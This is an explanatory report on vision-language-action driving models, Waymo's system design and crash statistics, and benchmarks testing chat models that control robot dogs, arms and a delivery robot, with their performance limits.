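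Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a closed loop, with 64 simulators running at once for about six days. They started from a small VLA trained by imitation, froze its language model and image encoder, and switched off its text output. The training changed only a correction that the system adds to the predicted path. NVIDIA now also offers tools for closed-loop training, described in its *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*.

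The largest driving models are too big to run on a car's computer. Alpamayo 2 Super, released in August 2026, combines a language model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and an action expert with 2.3 billion. It was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving and uses about 70 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026). NVIDIA suggests distilling it into smaller models that run on the company's in-car computer. In distillation, a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Xu and colleagues instead started with a model of half a billion parameters, because a version with 8 billion made only 0.4 decisions a second.

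### How well they drive

| Model | Parameters | Decisions per second | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveGPT4-V2 | 0.5 billion | 8.1 | Longest6: score of 70 |
| CLEAR | about 1 billion | not published | Longest6 v2: score of 40, success on 25% of routes; Bench2Drive: score of 87, success on 70% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.5 to 7 billion | about 10 | AlpaSim, 75 hard scenes: 0.50 km between incidents |
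| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | not published | AlpaSim, 913 scenes: score of 1.50 |

The Longest6 benchmark has 36 long routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each route's score is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. DriveGPT4-V2 averages 70, the same score as a car that finishes a route but runs one red light.

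Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. Longest6 v2 is harder, with 5 to 21 such situations on each route of one to two kilometres. SimLingo, an earlier VLA trained by imitation, succeeded on 67% of the Bench2Drive routes but on none in Longest6 v2. Most of the difference comes from the number of situations per route, because a model that gets through each situation two times in three will get through ten in a row only about 2% of the time. Short tests therefore make these models look much closer to unsupervised driving than they are. After reinforcement learning, the model in CLEAR still failed on three of every four long routes.

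AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, rebuilds recorded drives in three dimensions so that it can show what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken another path. Its score is the average distance in kilometres between incidents, where an incident is the car leaving the road or coming too close to someone. Alpamayo 2 Super's 1.50 is only slightly better than the 1.37 of a model with 10 billion parameters, and the margins of error overlap. The two Alpamayo results in the table are not comparable because the scenes differ. NVIDIA chose hard scenes for the 75-scene test, so the score of 0.50 kilometres is weak evidence of performance on ordinary streets. A test car running Alpamayo-R1 drove on such streets without human intervention, but Cao and colleagues do not say how far.

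### In cars on sale

XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, began putting its second-generation VLA into customers' cars in April 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *何小鹏：VLA 2.0走向全球进入确定模式 海外用户2027年可体验* (2026). The system can drive in cities without navigation, go around unusually shaped vehicles and give way to pedestrians at night. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports that a major new version followed on 22 September.

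The new version resembles Alpamayo in several ways. It uses flow matching to generate several possible paths and reinforcement learning to favour the more human-like ones, according to 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车宣布进入主驾无人关键道路验证阶段，第二代VLA实现L2至L4能力贯通* (2026). It keeps the last 30 seconds of driving in memory and predicts what nearby road users may do in the next six seconds. It also compresses its tokens, and a distilled version runs in cars with less powerful computers.

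XPeng says that the system matches a human driver's efficiency on daily commutes, but that claim doesn't cover safety. In customers' cars it remains a driver-assistance system, so it belongs at the level of driving on public roads with a human ready to take over. XPeng's robotaxis use the same VLA and were cleared in August for road tests in Guangzhou with no safety driver at the wheel. The company has also tested the system in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July, and 凤凰网科技's *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026) reports that XPeng plans the first deliveries outside China for the first half of 2027.

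Li Auto, another Chinese maker, launched its own VLA in August 2025 with its i8 electric car. Drivers can give it spoken instructions, and its language model reasons about the scene before another network generates the car's path.

### The dispute over the language step

Chinese companies disagree about whether a car should reason in language before acting. In August 2025 Jin Yuzhi, who ran Huawei's smart-car business, rejected the vision-language-action (VLA) approach and said Huawei preferred to go directly from perception to action. XPeng said in November 2025 that its second-generation model, which is still called VLA, no longer translated camera images into language before acting.

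Critics of the language step argue that it takes time and that words describe geometry poorly. For example, "The van is close on the right" leaves out the distance that the steering depends on. Supporters reply that reasoning helps in rare situations for which there is little driving data, and that engineers can read it afterwards to work out what went wrong.

In one of the few direct comparisons, Cao and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same clips with and without written reasoning. On difficult recorded scenes, reasoning cut the error in the predicted path from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. About half of that gain appeared when the model only named the manoeuvre before predicting the path. In closed-loop simulation, the share of scenes in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, well within the margin of error. When the researchers counted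 only the encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres.

Reasoning thus seems to help somewhat, but it makes each decision take more than three times as long (99 milliseconds instead of 29). This makes a better case for writing out reasons only when the scene is unusual, which the researchers suggest as future work, than for doing so ten times a second on an empty motorway.

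XPeng's September version also brings language back in another way, by linking the driving model to a vision-language model in the cabin, as 凤凰网科技's *小鹏汽车：第二代VLA全新版本9月面向Ultra和Ultra se车型开启推送* (2026) reports. Passengers can tell the car to pull over or to park nearby, according to 吴 (2026), in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型迎来首次重大升级 AI开始理解"时间*. Talk2Drive used its language model for much the same purpose.

### What is left of the language model

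How far these cars show that a language model can drive depends on what the language model still contributes after retraining. DriveGPT4-V2 can no longer produce a sentence, because its designers removed the part that chooses words. The remaining network's starting values came from training on text and pictures.

One could test directly how much those values help by training the same network twice, starting once from the language model and once from random numbers. Xu and colleagues made a similar comparison. Their system scored 47 on Longest6 when it started from a language model trained only on text, and 56 when it started from one that had also learned from pictures with text. Changes to the camera input and the training targets raised the score to 63, and the teacher model raised it to 70. Learning from pictures helped, but both starting models had been trained on text, so the experiment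 cannot show how much the text helped.

Comparing models of different sizes gives a hint of how much general knowledge helps with driving. The version with 8 billion parameters presumably had far more general knowledge than the one with half a billion, yet it scored only 65, against 63 for the smaller model. NVIDIA found a larger benefit. Its path error was 11% smaller with 7 billion parameters than with half a billion, but its smallest model also used a different image encoder.

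Networks with no language model do about as well. On Bench2Drive, HiP-AD has the same score as Shi and colleagues' best model and succeeds on 69.1% of routes, while their model succeeds on 69.5%. On Longest6, Transfuser++, which also uses lidar, scored 65, more than DriveGPT4-V2 did before it had its teacher's help, although Transfuser++ had been trained on more data. A language model is therefore a good starting point for a driving network, but hardly essential.

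General-purpose models may already be better than models trained to drive at reasoning in words about what to do on the road. On a benchmark of written reasoning about unusual road situations, NVIDIA reports a score of 0.502 for GPT-5.5 and 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, which had 3.7 million explanations of driving decisions in its training data. The benchmark does not test whether GPT-5.5 can steer. The driving data and the action expert add the ability to turn a sound judgement into an accurate path ten times a second, which is where the chat models in the Toyota fell short.

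## Robotaxis in service and the systems inside them

Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, already contain a language model. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, used Google's Gemini to train part of its driving system. But the language model's output is only advisory, and separate networks trained on driving data handle the tasks that need fast responses.

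### Services in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars in November. By the end of June, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data.

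The most detailed figures come from California, where the state regulator collects them. Waymo gave 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, which was 50% more than a year earlier. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates that the cars had no passenger for 48% of the miles they drove between July and September.

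In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five cities, which is about the size of Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). XPeng is still road-testing its robotaxis in China.

### How a Waymo drives

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three networks that turn the sensor readings into a path for the car.

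The first, the sensor fusion encoder, combines readings from all the sensors over time. It matches lidar distances to pixels in the camera images to place each object precisely in three dimensions, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. In early self-driving systems, a programmer decided what to record about an object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Waymo's encoder learns its own way to describe each object as a list of numbers, which can capture details no programmer thought to include, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

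The second network is the vision-language model, which interprets unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini and fine-tuned it on driving data, so it counts as a model trained for the task. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, a system that considers only free space would drive past. The vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route.

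The third network, the world decoder, uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car. In earlier research on prediction, Waymo treated traffic as a kind of conversation, because each driver's move depends on everyone else's. According to Understanding AI, the network in that research generated movements much as a language model generates words, with tokens for actions such as slowing down by 3 mph. It learned by predicting the recorded paths of human drivers.

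Waymo trains the three networks together. When the decoder's output is poor, the training software adjusts the decoder and the two networks that supply its input. The full-size models are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo distils them into smaller ones.

Before the car follows a path, a separate system checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and can reject it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this check as AI-based, so at least part of it is presumably learned too. The cars also use detailed maps as an extra input, which helps in poor visibility and leaves the computer more time to process whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

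Much of the training happens in simulation. Replaying a recorded drive has limited use because the other cars don't react to the robotaxi. Waymo's simulator generates traffic that does react, so the system can learn the effects of braking or swerving. Another model, the Critic, checks for bad driving in the simulator and on the road, and Waymo uses the results to help train the next version of the system.

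A car that encounters something confusing can also request information from a remote worker, then continue driving itself. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, or one every 206 miles (about 330 kilometres).

No company appears to have published a test in which a chat model took over one of these jobs, so the last column below is a judgement based mainly on how chat models performed in the Toyota.

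| Part | Learned? | Could a general-purpose model do the job today? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion encoder | Yes | No. Chat models are too slow and locate objects too roughly. |
| Vision-language model | Yes | Probably much of it, because hints can be rough and a little late. |
| World decoder | Yes | No. The car needs accurate new paths many times a second. |
| Path check | At least partly | No, though hand-written rules could do some of it. |
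| Maps | Partly | It could read signs, but could not measure positions accurately. |
| Simulator | Yes | It could write scenarios, but could not generate matching camera and lidar data. |
| Critic | Yes | Probably much of it, because there is no hurry. |
| Remote assistance | No, people do it | Possibly, because people also take seconds to answer. |

Waymo gives similar reasons for not letting its vision-language model drive. It says such models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. Both weaknesses were obvious in the Toyota test. Waymo therefore uses the model only to give hints to faster networks, as in the radio-controlled car.

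A chat model could probably replace the Gemini-based part more easily than any other part of the car's system, as GPT-5.5's result on NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark suggests. But the car would still need the encoder and the decoder, which make up most of the other machine learning that the question excludes.

### The safety record

Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes per mile that killed or seriously injured someone.

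The second figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the same calculation gives about 79% to 85%. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

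These ranges account only for chance. The comparison also depends on the human benchmark, which Waymo bases on police records with two adjustments. It raises the number of human injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, did its own study with a different method. During the years it covers, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, but people often don't call the police about them. (Since June 2025 the federal threshold has been closer to the one for police reports.) In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the reports on 977 incidents involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable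 person would have told the police about each one. At least two of the three researchers had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case.

The study found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers still ran into them fairly often.

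The two studies find similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but use very different benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo assumes that people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27. Waymo's two adjustments and the larger area around the city that the IIHS study covers probably explain much of the gap. With the lower benchmark, the reduction in San Francisco is 76% instead of 90%. The size of the benefit in any one city is therefore uncertain, but Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark.

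The IIHS study uses mileage figures from Waymo, so it is not completely independent of the company. Other operators publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable crash rates for them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and so covers every company that reports crashes. But this method can't measure how often any company's cars crash.

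Critics point out that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% less common, and airbags inflate whether or not a Waymo has passengers. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but probably not most of it.

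Another objection is that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its cars' effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is a fair answer to a question about public health. However, the new United Nations rules require cars to perform as well as a competent driver, and competent drivers presumably crash less than average. The two studies do not show how much less often Waymo's cars crash than competent drivers do.

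Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models, so newer equipment does not explain much of the difference.

The effect of remote assistance on the crash figures is harder to isolate, because the cars could call for human help and no one has published figures for the same cars without it. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance practice in line with the industry's best.

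### Where robotaxis still fail

The safety comparisons leave out freeways, where some of Waymo's most serious recent problems happened. In June 2026 the company recalled thousands of cars because some had driven past closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo had already stopped driving on freeways and resumed at the end of July.

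The fault then recurred. Three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and in a separate incident a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, starting on 11 November. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto. The company has since paused freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

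Later in November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the second case, cars had stopped for police hand signals but failed to stay stopped.

School buses are another recurring problem. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, but Waymos in Atlanta and Austin drove past such buses. Waymo said it had fully installed a software fix by 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents reported to the US road safety regulator happened after that date. The regulator opened an inquiry into the fix on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

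The car had to interpret a closure sign, a raised hand or a bus's flashing lights, and then act on it. Most of these failures probably had little to do with reaction time or measuring distance. People who expect general-purpose models to improve driving could cite these cases, because general knowledge ought to help with them.

Yet Waymo already has a model trained using Gemini, and Waymo cites police hand signals as an example of what that model is for. It is unclear whether the model misread the officers' signals or the rest of the system gave too little weight to a correct hint. The version in the car may also have lost some of the larger model's knowledge during distillation. A better model might fix a misreading, but it would not be enough on its own if the system ignored a correct hint.

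### One network or several

Tesla relies on cameras alone. It replaced its separate modules with one network that takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving commands. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that separate modules had been easier to debug but that writing human values into code proved very difficult. How much room to give a cyclist, for instance, depends on the width of the road and the oncoming traffic, and a network can learn such compromises from examples.

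Wayve, the British company behind LINGO-2, also favours a single network and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. Supporters of this approach often cite the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods given more data and computing power tend to overtake carefully engineered ones.

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, argue the opposite in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023). They start from the mean time between failures, the average time a system drives before it makes a serious mistake. They estimate that Tesla's software managed about one hour in a live demonstration that year. They accept that a single network might reach several hours, but argue that each further tenfold improvement is harder than the last.

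At Waymo's benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, people drive about 265,000 miles between such crashes, or roughly 13,000 hours at an average of 20 mph. Many software failures would not injure anyone, so hours between failures and hours between injury crashes aren't directly comparable, but a system that fails every hour is clearly far from ready to drive alone. The argument about the standard still holds, although the evidence about Tesla is three years old.

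Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also argue that engineers must be able to fix a repeated mistake immediately without making the system worse elsewhere. They doubt this is possible in one huge network. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that such fixes can be hard with several networks too.

Motional, which develops robotaxis with Hyundai, has moved to a small number of large networks while keeping what it calls safety backstops. Its chief executive writes in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models* (Major, 2025) that a single network alone gets 80 or 90%, perhaps 95%, of the way to a solution, which is not enough to remove the driver. Major does not explain what the percentages measure, so they are better read as an experienced developer's opinion than as a measurement.

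Waymo says it tried a single network, but the network could not meet its safety standard at scale. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that a design like EMMA makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy. With separate parts, engineers can check whether the encoder found every object in a scene before they examine the decoder's response. Waymo also reports that its models perceive much better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing.

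All of these companies have money at stake. Mobileye sells the kind of engineered system it recommends, and Motional is trying to show that its redesign was the right choice. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour the company with the longest record. Tesla benefits if cameras are enough, because its cars have no lidar. Wayve raised a billion dollars on the promise of a new approach. Waymo has the strongest evidence, since it has published results from hundreds of millions of driverless miles, but those results show only that its own design works, not that a simpler one would fail.

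The designs may also be more similar than the companies suggest. Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert" subsystem, but the company has published little about it. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov notes that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train a system with several parts that way too. Understanding AI argues that Waymo without its sensor fusion encoder would look much like Tesla or Wayve, and that Waymo could remove the encoder if it stopped being useful. The car would then have fewer networks, but they would still be trained on driving data.

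## Chat models given control of robot bodies

Waymo doesn't let its vision-language model steer because such models respond too slowly and have a poor sense of space. These weaknesses are easier to study separately in robots, because a simulator can pause, and a robot arm can stay still, while a slow model responds. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) describes Embody, a benchmark that puts general-purpose models in control of an arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, mostly in simulation.

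Anthropic published the results in July 2026. Six of the twelve models tested were versions of its own model, Claude, and the rest came from OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest overall score, 0.39, and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest, 0.12. The ranking calls for some caution because Anthropic was comparing its own products with those of competitors. The low scores are easier to trust, since Anthropic had little reason to make its best model look worse than it was.

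### Four ways to connect a model to a robot

The models' results depended about as much on the interface as on the model. Berman and colleagues compared four interfaces, listed here from most to least detailed control.

- **Direct control.** The model sets the force of each motor, one command after another. With the arm, it sets small movements of the gripper instead.
- **Code.** The model writes a Python function that converts sensor readings into motor commands. The function then runs by itself.
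- **Reinforcement learning.** The model designs the reward and the training for a small network, trains it in a simulator and puts it in charge of the robot.
- **A pretrained policy.** The model gives instructions such as a walking speed and direction to a network that people trained beforehand, and that network moves the joints.

A model that controls the robot directly works unaided, and one that writes a controller uses a tool. Only the other two interfaces add a second machine learning system.

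The researchers began with simple bodies: a pendulum to balance, a hopping robot and TwinFlipper, a pinball-like game they invented so that no model could have seen it in training. Old and new models did about equally poorly on their first attempts, but the newer ones improved more on later attempts, as Astra and Fable did in the car park. Most models did better by writing code than by training a network, probably because training requires several choices that all have to work together. GPT-5.4 was the exception in TwinFlipper, where it was the only model that consistently trained a good player.

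### Robots with legs

No model got the simulated humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, to stand up from the floor, whether the model set the motors, wrote code or trained a network. Later versions of Claude were better at keeping the robot upright when it started on its feet.

The robot dog, a Unitree Go2, has 12 joints and was easier to control. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each wrote code that balanced it for nearly two seconds. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 wrote controllers of similar quality but did much worse when they set the motors directly. Opus 4.6 could balance the dog by direct control but could not make it stand up. Only a few models balanced it well on the first attempt, and the simulator put the dog back on its feet before each new attempt.

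In these tests, Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model worked out its next command. Real-time control would need about 83 commands a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4 a second, even without written reasoning. At that speed, a model needs 7 to 14 minutes to produce the 166 or so commands for two seconds of balancing, and a real robot would have fallen long before then. To balance a real robot dog this way, a model would have to be 200 to 400 times faster. The scores for direct control therefore measure how well a model chooses forces, without the delay that caused so much trouble in the Toyota. Having the model write code instead largely avoids the problem, because the finished function runs at full speed without the model.

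A pretrained policy moved the robot dog's legs, so the models only had to navigate. They received images from a forward camera and set the robot's walking and turning speeds. The eleven tasks included finding a table with a large blue X on it, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after the markers along the route had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at its highest reasoning setting, and Opus 4.6 scored about 40. The models managed simple routes but lost track of where the robot was.

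Planning a whole route in advance was also hard. In one task, the model saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished even once after twenty practice runs, so the models had probably learned one sequence of commands rather than how to plan a route.

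### Kitchen tasks with an arm

A fixed arm does not need to balance, so the researchers left the simulator running while the models worked. The tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera pictures and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but not the objects' positions.

When controlling robots directly, the models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models usually got further before they failed. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but made more mistakes afterwards and finished fewer tasks.

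The researchers then added MolmoAct, a VLA trained to control robot arms. It proposed each movement, which the chat model could accept, change or replace. Every chat model completed far more tasks this way than by direct control, but MolmoAct did even better alone. Mythos Preview did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overruled good proposals too often.

Supervision was more useful on three new tasks, none of which MolmoAct could complete by itself. Older Claude models accepted its proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, where the proposals were good. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 accepted far fewer and did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of the tasks. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, as with RT-2 and the German flag, general knowledge seems to have helped on tasks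 the robot data didn't cover.

### Why the models failed

To find out what was holding the models back, Berman and colleagues gave them extra information. The most useful aids reported a direction or a position. A compass, which gave the dog's heading in degrees, improved navigation for every model at every reasoning setting. For the arm, a cursor let the model move a small red X over the gripper camera's picture and ask what object was there and how far away it was. On a subset of ten kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 in 50 attempts to 16 in 50.

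Giving the models extra images mostly made little difference. Neither depth maps, which show distance as colour, nor labelled outlines of the objects reliably helped with the robot arm or robot dog. A camera behind the dog raised Mythos Preview's navigation score by 10.7 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6.

More reasoning rarely helped either and sometimes made results worse. Mythos Preview was again an exception in navigation, where its score rose from 40 at a low reasoning setting to 54 at the highest. GPT-5.4 also benefited in the balance tests.

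Newer models get more from ordinary pictures than older models do. When detailed written descriptions replaced the pictures, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, evidently because they had been getting spatial details from the pictures that the descriptions left out.

The most likely explanation for these results is that the models could recognise what was in front of the robot but could not judge accurately where it was. Ramabadran and colleagues similarly found that the models steered the Toyota better once the car reported its steering on the same scale as their commands. A compass is cheap to add to a robot and involves no machine learning. The cursor is harder to reproduce outside a simulator, because a simulator already has every object's name and position. On a real robot, a depth camera can measure distance, but a separate network or the chat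 model itself still has to recognise the object.

### A real robot dog and a butter delivery

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real Go2 robot dog. They did too few runs to give success rates, but the failures resembled those in simulation. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) used the same type of robot to test how much Claude helps with programming robots, and Anthropic has a similar benchmark for drones, called Drone-Bench.

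In one test, the table with the blue X stood about 25 feet (7.6 metres) behind the robot dog. The models turned the dog until the table came into view and walked it forward, but they often stopped more than a metre short. Older models sometimes walked the dog past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the dog towards the door, so someone had to stop it.

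On another run, the researchers drew a crosshair in the middle of the camera image. Opus 4.6 used it to notice that the dog was walking down a hallway at a slight angle, and corrected the course. But it also concluded that a small bin was out of the way because the bin appeared to the left of the crosshair. The bin was actually directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

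Every model failed to steer the robot dog once round the office corridors, whatever aids the researchers provided. Some did not recognise the opening to the next corridor. Others wrongly judged that the dog had already turned into it, so they turned again or went the wrong way. The pretrained policy handled the walking, so these failures came from the chat models' vision and memory.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) made the physical part easier still by giving chat models a small wheeled robot with software for making maps, planning routes and avoiding obstacles. The model chose actions from a list, such as driving a set distance, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending a message. Its job was to find a package of butter and deliver it to someone in the building. The researchers at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in real-world jobs, divided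 this job into five tasks and added a sixth that combined them.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of its 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 37% of the time and GPT-5 30%. Three people who had never seen the building steered the robot with the same tools through a web page and succeeded 95% of the time.

The models' success rates were lowest in the two tasks that required them to pay attention to people. In one, the recipient had left the place marked on the map, and the model had to notice and ask where they were. The models never succeeded, while people always did. In the other, the robot had to wait until someone confirmed taking the butter. The models did so in 10% of attempts and people in 67%. Grok 4, for example, sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing the delivery.

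The models also planned routes badly. When Sharrock and colleagues limited each movement to 4 metres, the models kept choosing points in a straight line to the target, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60% of these attempts, but the researchers attributed this to failed movements that carried the robot round a corner by luck.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about robots, scored 27%, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only 30 attempts per model, the difference could be due to chance, but the results give no evidence that the extra training helped. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

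### GPT-6 Astra on simulated arms

Embody's results for direct control of an arm were out of date within about two months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. The study put no learned system between the chat model and the robot and did no robot training, so Astra counts as unaided. Astra received three camera pictures and the positions of the arms, without depth measurements, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software then calculated the joint movements.

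Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 attempts. That put it ahead of all 40 policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard, all of which had robot training. GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9% with the same controls, so a convenient interface can't explain Astra's success. The table compares the success rates of Astra, GPT-5.5 and DM0.5, the best of the trained policies.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | DM0.5 |
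|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 1.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 0.0% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 0.9% | 19.3% |

Astra's lead comes entirely from tasks with open-ended instructions and varied scenes. In 40% of attempts, it solved an equation by placing the right symbol, which no trained policy ever did. But it never succeeded in inserting tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did in 59% of attempts, and it built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best trained policy. Zhang and colleagues gave the chat models a written description of each task and its scoring, which the trained policies did not have. This may have helped Astra somewhat, although GPT-5.5 had the same text.

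Astra may have improved so much on the earlier OpenAI model because it had learned from robot recordings, and outsiders can't rule this out. Astra's strengths differ from those of the trained policies, which is weak evidence against it. The researchers also took eight arrangements of a simple picking task that Astra had already solved and changed how the robot worked. Astra succeeded in six of the eight when the camera pictures were mirrored, and in four when the directions of its commands were reversed. In one of those four, it noted that it had forward and backward the wrong way round. These results are further evidence against training on robot recordings, because a model that relied on memorised movements would probably have done worse.

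*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a version of LIBERO with changes in lighting, camera position, layout and wording. Astra succeeded in 47.5% of attempts on four demanding tasks, using only ordinary pictures and the robot's own readings. This result is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 5.5% in Embody because the tasks and commands differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

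Unlike the models in Embody, Astra seemed to benefit from depth maps. Details of the cameras' positions and lenses raised its success rate to 60%, and a depth map raised it to 67.5%. With only 40 attempts in each condition, some of the improvement may be due to chance. Astra may also be better than earlier models at reading such maps. When the researchers asked it to estimate distances from pictures and camera details, its average error in three examples was between 2 and 4 centimetres, which is accurate enough to reach for a bowl but not to insert a plug.

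Astra used touch measurements better as text than as images. In five tasks such as inserting a plug or placing a bottle on a shelf, it succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% with images from touch sensors added, and 50% with the same forces written as text. This agrees with Embody's results for the compass.

The two teams got opposite results when they showed Astra a recording of the task. Zhou and colleagues found that pictures, movements and written steps from an expert's attempt raised success on five LIBERO tasks from 64% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues found that a demonstration lowered success on RoboDojo from 22.9% to 17.9% with pictures and gripper positions, and to 12.9% with text. Zhang's demonstrations showed the objects in a different layout, and Astra may have copied positions that no longer applied. Demonstrations don't change Astra's weights, so it remains a general-purpose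 model, but if it needs one for every new job, someone still has to record robot data.

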